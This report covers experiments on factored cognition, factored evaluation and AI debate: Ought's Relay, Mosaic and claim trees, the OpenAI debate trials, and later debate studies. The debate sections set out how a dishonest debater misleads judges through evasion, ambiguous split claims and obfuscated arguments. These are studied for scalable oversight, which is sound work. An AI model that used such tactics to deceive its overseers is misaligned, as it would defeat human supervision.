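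Ought at first asked participants to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many of the linked texts. It replaced this with a rule it called "no holds barred", which let participants do anything the software allowed to answer the main question. This makes the results easier to interpret, because it is hard to know how strictly people kept to a voluntary restriction.

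The 90 seconds came out of a *time budget*. Each workspace starts with one, and a participant uses it up by working there or by passing time to the subquestions she asks. If every question above the bottom level splits into two, a tree with five levels has 31 questions, and the 15 with subquestions need a second visit to combine the answers. That makes 46 visits, or 69 minutes of work. A sixth level brings the total to 94 visits and 141 minutes. Most of this time goes into asking subquestions and combining answers, and only the participants at the bottom level answer questions directly.

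These invented trees take about as much work as the real ones. Ought found that a reading question that takes one person 5–10 minutes takes at least 1–2 hours with factored cognition. That is at least twelve times as long, if we compare low figure with low and high with high. Ought doesn't specify whether these are hours of elapsed time or of labour. If they are elapsed time, and eight people worked in parallel throughout, the labour could be nearly a hundred times that of a single reader. Sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups answered just a few of the questions they attempted.

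The factor of twelve is much higher than Relay's 1.7, but the two numbers measure different things. The Relay figure comes only from chains that succeeded, whose players had ten minutes at a time and could read everything, while Mosaic's participants had 90 seconds and saw almost nothing. An SAT question is also an unfavourable case for splitting, since a good reader takes in the passage once and answers from memory, while the tree has to supply that shared context again in every workspace. SAT questions can't show how much this would affect a problem that takes one person a month. Such a problem might suffer less, because the work includes many parts that are long enough to hand over, or more, if what the person learns in the first week affects everything afterwards.

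Ought concluded from the sessions that 90-second turns do force people to split up the work, but that the "frantic action" they cause may make the problem harder than it needs to be. Ought dropped the time limit in the last of the seven sessions and became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters of reading and writing per workspace. With a text limit, participants can think for as long as they like about the little they see.

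SAT passages in those years ran to between 500 and 750 words, and 600 words is about 3,600 characters. If each person can read only 400 characters, it takes nine people to read a 600-word passage once. If all nine send summaries to one person with the same limit, each summary can have only about 44 characters, or seven words. A middle layer of three people allows longer summaries. Each of the three could read three summaries of about 20 words and pass on 20 words of their own. But whatever reaches the top has then gone through two rounds of compression by people who may not know the main question. If the answer depends on the tone of one phrase in the fourth paragraph, someone at the bottom has to realise that the phrase matters, or someone further up has to think of asking about it.

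### Oracles

Many subquestions in such a tree are ones that people could clearly break down and answer. Watching them do so teaches the experimenter little and may use up the hour. Ought therefore introduced *oracles*, participants with unlimited time and full background information, who directly answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about decomposition. The other participants work on the rest.

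If an oracle answers one of every two subquestions in the five-level tree above, ordinary participants handle a single path of five questions instead of all 31. That path needs nine visits, which take less than 14 minutes at 90 seconds each. The saving grows with each additional level.

But somebody has to choose which subquestions are easy, and may be wrong. A subquestion that looks routine to a person who has read the whole passage might be one that isolated participants would get wrong. An oracle also knows the main question and can unintentionally include a helpful detail in an answer, which no isolated participant could have done. So a success with oracles shows only that people can do the difficult part of the splitting if all the answers below it are correct. A failure is more informative, because if the group can't reach the answer even with perfect help on the easy parts, more time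 for those parts would not have helped.

### Which failures came from splitting the work

The two designs failed for different combinations of reasons, and Relay's are harder to separate. Skill at Project Euler varies a lot, and as Ought pointed out, some participants could not have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time. A chain of such people may fail for the same reason that each of them would have failed alone. In principle, the experiment could have avoided this by having each player first try a few comparable problems alone, then building chains only from those who solved them. Nobody did this, so the solo times in the table are estimates.

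Inexperience accounts for another part. A good Relay player makes a small contribution that leaves the next person in a better position, but most people given ten minutes and a puzzle do the opposite. Ought found that participants needed several attempts to learn this. The 98 participants made 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three each, and a smaller number of players made many of these attempts, so most volunteers must have stopped before they had learned the game. Players also couldn't judge whether the code they inherited from strangers was sound, and sometimes it wasn't. Ought switched to fixed teams to address these problems, and later decided not to continue with Relay. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the experiment had taught him about factored cognition in general, he said he couldn't conclude much, because the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software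 could each explain the result.

Mosaic's results are easier to interpret in one respect. Staff of OpenAI or MIRI can certainly answer SAT questions, so a lack of skill can't explain why most of the questions went unfinished. A shortage of time explains much of this, and Ought believed that the groups could have answered many or all of the questions if they'd had longer. The lack of shared working norms also contributed. For instance, participants disagreed on whether to use up a time budget or give back the time they couldn't use well.

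In another respect, the sessions were easier than factored cognition with truly isolated participants. With fewer than ten people and dozens of visits per tree, the same person will often see several questions from one passage and begin to guess what it is about. One LessWrong reader estimated, on admittedly sloppy assumptions, that a system would need between 600 and 36,000 registered users to finish a tree within three hours at any time of day without participants picking up context this way.

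Apart from the effects of skill, practice, tools and time, splitting a problem creates work of its own. In both designs, people who each hold a small part of a problem spend much of their effort reconstructing or conveying what a single person would simply remember. A compact description sometimes makes this easy, as in Prize Strings. Players in the 41-player chain had no easy way to convey what the code was supposed to do, though a better habit of testing might still have saved their attempt. None of the 36 unsolved problems has been proven impossible for people to split.

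Splitting clearly works on one kind of task, where the procedure is known in advance. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which one can write any computation. He evaluated two small expressions step by step while the program recorded his actions. From those recordings, the program could evaluate every other expression without further help. On Project Euler or the SAT, however, participants have to find a procedure as they go.

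In December 2018, Ought said that if it had to draw a conclusion, it would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question, but thought it likely that the sessions hadn't reached the core difficulty. Stuhlmüller said the sessions were meant to get good feedback on the set-up, which kept changing from week to week, and that it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the real question. He also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in presenting the idea through examples that break down a particular problem, such as a numerical estimate. To go far beyond what the person at the top could do alone, participants would have to spell out general methods for learning and for reasoning with new concepts, which he thought would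 be harder to get right.

According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a few experiments showed that any task of interesting complexity needs an extremely large question tree if people have to produce the answer in pieces. This was one reason Ought switched, in March 2019, to having people judge answers that experts had already written.

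## Judging answers in short steps, and the related debate experiments

After March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments judged answers instead of producing them. Experts wrote complete answers however they liked, and participants split up the work of judging them, each seeing only a small piece. This is called *factored evaluation*. For example, rather than list all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might have to choose between "dog" and "cat" as answers to the same question.

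Ought gave four reasons for the change, one of which was the size of the trees. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, it seems wasteful to have a tree of strangers reproduce them, as long as somebody can judge the results. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. A finished Sudoku takes 27 small checks, one for each row, column and box, and each check could go to a person who sees only those nine digits. It is much harder to see how such people could fill in the grid.

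Ought's experiments had already moved partway toward factored evaluation by having oracles answer the easy branches of a tree. An experiment comes close to factored evaluation if an adversary chooses which branches are left for the other participants and wins by finding a place where the splitting fails.

The remaining reason concerns training. A model can copy a demonstration of how to split up a task, but if it can't copy it exactly, developers need a way to tell harmless departures from harmful ones. Judging which of two answers is better gives them one, and they can use the judgment as a reward.

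The change also made the planning less visible. When people produce an answer in pieces, most of the planning is in messages that others can read. Judges in factored evaluation see only the experts' answers and their defence of them, and the experts may have reached those answers by any method, including a hidden search. At best, judges could reject a bad plan because of what it contains, without learning how the planner came up with it.

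### One round of the game

A judge has to decide what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thinks of an album. She may read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, so she can never read the whole review. An honest expert and a malicious expert have both read it, and each offers an answer. The malicious expert tries to get her to accept a plausible answer that is wrong. She can rely only on the experts' quotations, because neither expert may misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appears.

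Suppose the honest expert answers that the reviewer admires the album, and the malicious one answers that the reviewer considers it a failure and quotes the words "a glorious mess". The judge can ask whether the reviewer means "mess" as a criticism. Both experts answer this question, and a different judge, who may also read only 650 characters, chooses between their answers and sends the winning one back to the first judge. The first judge can ask up to six questions like this before she decides.

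The second judge can also ask questions, each of which goes to another judge, and a branch ends only when a judge chooses an answer without asking any. If judges in the top three levels each asked all six questions and those in the fourth asked none, one review would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges.

Real trees were smaller than that but still became unmanageable. Ought describes an extreme case that ran for more than two months without producing an answer to the top-level question. In that time, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. That is between four and five assignments per subquestion and about nine per person. Someone who has worked on nine assignments in the same tree probably knows a fair amount about the review, so the participants were less isolated than the design intended.

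Ought introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch to get trees to finish. The two experts agree on one path through the tree, and on every other branch each accepts the other's answer. In the example with 259 judges, this reduces the number needed to four. However, the result now depends on the experts choosing the path that contains their actual disagreement.

In autumn 2019, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. It used "reliably" to mean that judges would consistently pick the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert. This is a high standard, but a lower one would be of little use for supervising an AI system that may be trying to deceive its judges.

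Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played and tried to win. Some did, but many suited only the rules of this game or the habits of music reviewers. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work intensively on strategy, preferably people with some background in probability and logic. Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to compare the two answers, and then following it. This might let a judge go well beyond what she could work out alone, but it also makes her more like Yudkowsky's clerks, who follow rules without understanding where they lead. Another idea Ought collected was to have the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, so that judges could check it piece by piece.

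Participants also made mistakes unrelated to strategy, such as misreading a question or clicking on the wrong answer. Training reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, and a single mistake at the wrong step can let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore decided to have several people judge each step and to combine their judgments by some rule.

### Claim trees

The experiment that Ought published in January 2020 used both of these last ideas and dropped the back-and-forth questioning. It worked as follows:

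1. An expert reads a Roger Ebert film review and writes a main claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert has to be at least 90% sure of the verdict, whether the claim is true or false.
2. The same expert supports the claim, true or false, with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with short quotations. The result is a *claim tree*.
3. Another expert adds rebuttals, which may contain only quotations from the review.
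4. Judges who haven't read the review each see one step. Some see the main claim and the subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true. Others see a single subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely that is.

Ought built each tree in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the main claim alone. At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the layer of subclaims, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree. Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. The main claim was true in 24 of those 49 trees and false in 25. The whole dataset contains 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them for depth 2.

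To turn these judgments into a verdict, Ought first took a *percentile* of the estimates for each step. Suppose four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along the three gaps between these numbers, which is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, so the step scores 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges.

Ought then compared each score with a threshold and applied a *weakest-link rule*, by which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes. With a threshold of 50%, a tree whose steps score 80%, 75%, 60% and 17.5% fails because of the last step. The rule makes sense for an argument that needs all its steps. It also fits Ought's priority of not accepting false claims, even if that meant rejecting many true ones.

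Three measures describe the results. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are really true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. Ought reported these figures for depth 2 under several settings:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
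| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall with precision above 0.8. With those settings, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 24 of the 25 false ones. But with 49 trees and thousands of possible settings, some will do well by luck. Picking the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% in advance, which seems a natural choice, would have given an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false.

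The depth-0 results show how much such a search can overstate a method's performance. Judges at depth 0 saw only the main claim, with no other information to assess it. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick a side, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Yet the same search found a setting at which depth 0 had perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55, because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

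The judges probably did have some ability to spot bad steps. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step and found that nine of the trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, though the true probability is higher because Ought also chose this cut-off after seeing the data.

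There is much less evidence that splitting an argument further helps. With each depth at its best settings, judges reached the right verdict on 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought said it couldn't tell from these results whether the two differ. Depth 2 also had a small advantage unrelated to splitting, since judges of the main claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 of each. This comparison matters more to the larger hypothesis than overall accuracy does, because factored cognition is supposed to get stronger as trees grow. Ought hoped eventually to use depth-5 trees to judge claims about whole collections of books. Going from one layer to two is a very small test of that, so the lack of a clear gain doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis.

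### How errors build up

The weakest-link rule has a cost that grows with the length of the argument. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, and that these errors are independent of one another. A sound argument with *n* steps then survives with probability

0.9^n

If judges accept nine in ten sound steps and their errors are independent, the probability that they accept every step of a sound four-step argument is 0.66, so they will reject about a third of such arguments. For a thirty-step argument, the probability falls to 0.04.

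More judges per step would help a great deal if their errors really were independent. Under the same assumption of a 10% error rate, a majority vote gives these chances that a sound argument survives:

| Judges per step | 4 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 43% |
| 5 | 97% | 77% |

Checking one thirty-step argument with five judges per step takes 150 judgments. That might be practical if trained models do the judging, but the number of judgments helps explain why Ought's human trials stayed so small.

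Ought's best setting used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates for each step rather than a majority vote. With about seven judges per step, this is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave, so a single judge could cause a claim to be rejected by giving one step less than about 23%. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and 10 of the 24 true claims were accepted. If the judgments were independent and all steps equally hard, this would mean that judges gave a sound step such a low estimate only about 3% of the time. The low recall therefore doesn't require careless judges, since even rare low estimates lead to many rejections when any one of 32 judgments can veto a claim.

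But Ought could not simply abandon the veto, because its judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Their estimates for the same step also varied widely. Averaging them would have let more false claims through, while using the most sceptical estimate also removed many true ones.

The independence assumption is the weak point in this arithmetic. If a step is misleading, all its judges may make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it. Ought reviewed the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and counted nine false claims accepted and twelve true ones rejected (one more error in total than an accuracy of 0.59 implies). In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, an individual step was too complex.

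One of these claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as anyone who had read the whole review would know, for instance because one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal had to be a quotation of about 200. No single quotation could refute the claim, so the judges had good reason to believe it even though it was false.

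In another tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice the gap. The expert who wrote the rebuttal couldn't point it out, because rebuttals could only use quotations and there was no sentence to quote that showed what was missing. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, which would probably have helped.

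Another problem was that the evidence for six of the twelve rejected true claims was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer can make it clear that a film is good through the way she describes three scenes, without ever writing that it is good. A reader of the whole paragraph sees this at once, but no short quotation from it is convincing. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, so better quality control would also have raised the score.

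Ought called the study exploratory and listed its flaws. Its own employees wrote the claims and knew the purpose of the experiment, and the same expert wrote a claim and the tree supporting it. The employees looked for claims that suited depth-2 trees, so the results may not carry over to claims that someone else picks. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to schedule around this and excluded judgments when participants said they had picked up context. The instructions also changed slightly during the study. The study gives weak evidence that isolated judges can find some bad steps in short arguments, and good evidence that the overall verdict depends heavily on how one combines their judgments.

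### Debate as one path through the tree

OpenAI ran related experiments in 2019 and 2020, led by Beth Barnes and Christiano, with help from Saunders, first author on Ought's claim-tree study. The experiments tested *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Training rewards the systems for winning, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to maintain.

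In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI alignment, Barnes described debate as another way to use the kind of tree found in HCH. The debaters know the whole tree of supporting claims, and the judge looks at a single path through it. For example, one debater recommends a holiday destination, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready, and the first replies that faster processing costs less than the flight to the alternative. The judge doesn't have to examine climate, hotels or visas unless a debater thinks the argument fails there. If a capable opponent has searched the tree for a flaw and the weakest claim it can find turns out to be sound, the judge has reason to trust the parts she didn't see.

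Debate is also much easier to test with people. Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 participants if none of them is to know the context. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

The OpenAI team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. People who understood the physics played both debaters, one honest and one dishonest. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

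Many paid online workers didn't read carefully, so suitable judges took some work to find. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test that selected people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument without being able to solve the problem themselves.

In the early debates, participants wrote freely, and the results were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. The team decided that honesty needed a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small statistical one over some baseline. So it looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again. This is a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't measure how often any one version of the rules works.

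One weakness was that a dishonest debater could evade a question, by pretending not to understand it or answering with another one, until the judge lost track. The team then required debaters to make separate claims that their opponents could object to. The debate moved to one disputed claim at a time, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the whole debate. To choose which claim came next, a debater had to give up a small part of her score. An honest debater who knew where the error was could expect to win this back, but one who was only stalling would keep losing points.

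Narrowing the dispute in this way made ambiguity more of a problem. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. She splits the claim into three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If her opponent challenges the first part, she lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. Each half is defensible on some reading of "between", and a judge who sees only one half can't notice that 5 appears twice.

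The remedy was *cross-examination*. One can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a claim and later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which half is under attack, so it can't fit its answer to the dispute. If it settles on one meaning, the honest debater attacks the half that this meaning makes false, and if it gives different answers, the judge sees the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers sometimes replayed the debate from an earlier point. They also proposed bringing in a teammate who had read only up to the ambiguous claim.

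### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The team also found a weakness it could not fix, which Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because she reached the right answer in another way. But debate requires her to point to the mistake, and she can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

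They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two enormous primes. A well-known kind of test can establish that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can offer two claims:

- It has no prime factor smaller than X.
- It has no prime factor larger than X.

If she chooses X well, neither debater has any idea which claim is false. The honest debater would have to factor the number to find out. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They worry that debaters can build arguments of the same form about ordinary subjects.

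They give a recipe in terms of logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues:

1. A
2. If A, then F

Exactly one of these is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true therefore can't tell which one to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each of the two in the same way. To support A, she picks a new uncertain statement B and argues "if B, then A" together with "if that conditional holds, then A". At most one of these two is false, whether or not A and B are true. Once she has defended both original claims this way, exactly one of the four resulting claims is false.

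Each round of this doubles the number of claims and leaves a single false one among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise she sees ten sound claims, just as she would with an honest argument. The debaters were supposed to lead her to the flaw so that she wouldn't have to check at random, but here neither can.

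In practice the debaters choose a subclaim that sounds like something an honest physicist would say and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue from it and repeat the process, without using formal logic. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In their examples, which include an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, they saw no easy way to find the error without inspecting every claim.

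Honest arguments are often long and dependent on every one of their steps, so a judge can't simply distrust all arguments of that kind. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had about 30 claims before half of the tree was complete. An expert may know the answer through a shortcut, such as a feeling that energy conservation is the right approach, but she can't justify it to a layperson without spelling out everything the shortcut leaves out. To favour the honest side at the bottom of these trees, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim. That seems hard to achieve, given how widely Ought's judges disagreed about a quotation from a film review.

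A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that the honest one can quote any unsupported sentence. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The original hope was that debate could verify arguments far too large for that, because the judge would need to see only one path through the argument.

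Factored evaluation and debate therefore have opposite weaknesses. Ought's weakest-link rule requires somebody to check every step, so it doesn't need an expert who can locate the flaw. But longer arguments need more judgments, which raises the chance that a mistaken judge rejects a sound argument. Debate needs only a few judgments, so it depends on the debaters knowing where to look for the flaw.

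Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also be an important limit on amplification, where it arises when a decomposition includes a question the model doesn't know how to answer. The tree may then produce a wrong answer, and one can't always tell it from a tree with a good decomposition without unpacking all of it. Participants in Relay and Mosaic ran out of time, whereas this problem affects large trees that run to completion and give an answer that seems well supported.

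The experimental evidence for this is more limited than its reputation might suggest. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the example arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", and that others should not necessarily consider the matter established. She was nonetheless pessimistic. The logical construction shows that such arguments exist, but it is still an empirical question how often a dishonest debater could build a convincing one on an ordinary question against a practised opponent.

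Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the problem as an open area of research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical answer, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to identify the false one. The paper proves that an honest system can win if it can find at least one *stable* way of breaking up the claim, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The proof leaves open whether hard real questions usually have such a breakdown, which is close to what Ought had been trying to find out with people.

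### Later debates with human judges

Most later human experiments used simpler debates, in which one judge reads everything the debaters write. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the first studies limited human debaters to one or two turns, and that these debates did not make judges significantly more accurate on reading questions.

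The clearest success came from New York University, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Experienced student debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. As in Ought's Pitchfork game, the judge saw only arguments and verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions. The debates were also about a third shorter and revealed, on average, only 3.5% of the story.

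In 46% of the mistakes in these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. More practice could reduce both problems, which gives some reason for optimism. But sessions averaged about 1,000 words, so judges could follow the whole argument, and the experiment did not test what happens when they can't. Michael and colleagues mention that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge. Bowman lists the same possibility among the open questions in the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which name Barnes's 2020 work as one of their sources.

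Later experiments used language models as the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were more accurate with two AI debaters than with one AI adviser, again with debaters who could see a text that the judge could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage when people judged claims about COVID-19, mostly among those who already accepted the scientific consensus.

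*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these studies with human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and were chosen so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. The debaters had greater knowledge and skill than the judges, but no hidden text to quote from. Reading a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates corrected many mistaken beliefs but did not make individual judges reliable.

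Several judges did better than one, as Ought had expected in 2019. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with one another (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). This result fits factored evaluation, in which judges work alone and a rule combines their answers. However, these judges all read a complete debate of at most 600 words, and about a third of their combined verdicts were still wrong.

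## How the results were predicted and interpreted

Few people who followed Ought's work expected the early experiments to go well, even if they liked the idea. Shlegeris thought his own game might be hopeless for some tasks, and the organisers expected it to slow players down substantially. Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about factored cognition than its critics, made the most specific forecast.

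### Shah's forecast

Shlegeris had introduced Relay with the puzzle about cubes, which he thought would take him about five hours. Before anyone had played, Shah wrote in a Facebook comment, "I think I'd predict >50x slowdown on the cubes problem". If one person needs five hours, that slowdown means more than 250 hours of work, or more than 1,500 players with ten minutes each.

His reason was that explaining things is difficult. He thought even a copy of himself who knew the answer would struggle to explain it to a copy who didn't, and that explaining it to a different person would be much harder. His intuitive model was that the chain would never finish unless it happened to include an expert who could solve the whole problem in under ten minutes. He knew this model was wrong somewhere, because players might develop clever strategies he hadn't imagined, but he expected these to take a long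 time to appear.

Shah thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, because a player could probably explain an approach to it within one turn. He was quite uncertain about the slowdown. He found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer from the problem statement, and leave an explanation for later players to turn into code.

The original comment is probably not public, so this report relies on the copy that Shah posted in 2022 for its wording. That copy is consistent with Shlegeris's proposal, which contains the same puzzle and the same five-hour estimate.

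Relay never tested the fifty-fold slowdown, because Ought chose problems that it thought would take one person at most 90 minutes. On the four solved problems the slowdown was only about 1.7-fold, and nobody knows what it would have been on the other 36. Shah was right that explanation would be a bottleneck, since one volunteer spent entire turns reading other people's notes. Shah later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes, even with somewhat harder problems.

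### Wentworth's argument from ordinary companies

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, published what he called a rant on "problem factorization", his name for factored cognition. He argued that humans are bad at splitting up thinking, and that Ought had only confirmed what anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people already knows.

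Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders often argue that everyone in HCH is trying to help, while real bureaucrats play politics. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help. He thinks organisations perform badly mainly because coordination and good interfaces are scarce. Good interfaces are boundaries across which people can work together without having to know each other's jobs.

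Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. She has a rough idea of what she wants but doesn't know the law, so she relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one than the two of them together. The problem is centuries old and there is plenty of money in solving it, yet he thinks nobody has a good general solution. He had seen the same problem between product designers and engineers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers.

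A commenter with experience of engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, and somebody has to understand both to notice this. The commenter thought the same project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

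Wentworth then presents Relay as the experimental confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. He adds that this basically matches the official write-up.

Wentworth's account is partly accurate. Other evidence supports the complaint about the notes, but players solved Prize Strings, the success that *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes in most detail, by building on one another's work. That leaves only three solved problems in which a lone player could have done everything. Wentworth also remembers five-minute turns, though he says he isn't sure. They were ten minutes long. The difference matters because, with Relay's estimated loss of about four minutes per turn, a five-minute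 turn would leave only about one useful minute.

His dates are also puzzling. He recalls that Christiano told him about HCH and a "then-upcoming" Ought experiment in the summer of 2019, and that he asked what the fallback plan was for when the experiments inevitably failed. But Relay had ended in November 2018. By the summer of 2019 Ought was testing factored evaluation, and the post doesn't discuss those experiments or Mosaic. Either Wentworth misremembered the year, or he predicted the failure of one experiment and later described another. The omission is large because in October 2019 Ought reported that more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week on its experiments, about three times as many hours each week as Relay's volunteers worked in total.

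Wentworth called the post uncharitable and wrote that it conveyed his intuitions, which were usually less kind than his considered views. When a reader objected that such rants deliberately state a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position, he agreed. He thought the format was still worthwhile because writing down his intuitions takes much less time, so he actually does it.

The errors about Relay do little to weaken his main argument, which is based on companies. In the comments he granted that production lines and competitive markets split up work very well, and said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. On that view, Relay's puzzles were a fairly favourable case, apart from the short turns. He objects that an alignment strategy needs splitting to work almost everywhere. Researchers would have to split every subproblem,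 then split the resulting subproblems, and a single one that people can't split might make the whole strategy fail.

### Copies of one agent and a human bureaucracy

Wentworth's critics in the comments mostly did not dispute that Relay had gone badly. Shah posted his old forecast to show that he had predicted this, and Wentworth congratulated him. Shah thought they disagreed mainly about how closely a group of humans resembles a group of identical AI systems, and the experiments provide no evidence on that.

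Shah and Wei Dai pointed out that people in a bureaucracy have interests of their own, while copies of one agent need not. Wentworth replied that most of these proposals rely on systems that imitate humans, which would bring human habits with them. Shah was instead imagining an AI system with roughly human competence that is just trying to do the task and has no other human desires. He admitted that how to get such a system is a separate question and probably the hard part. But he thought that even copies with human desires would have less to fight over, because they are all the same.

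Wei Dai's case came from economics. Theories of why firms exist, and why markets are inefficient, rest on the assumption that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies disappear from the models, and the existence of large hierarchical firms becomes puzzling. Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. Prices give people incentives, but prices also show them what something costs somebody else, and they would need that information even if they all shared one goal.

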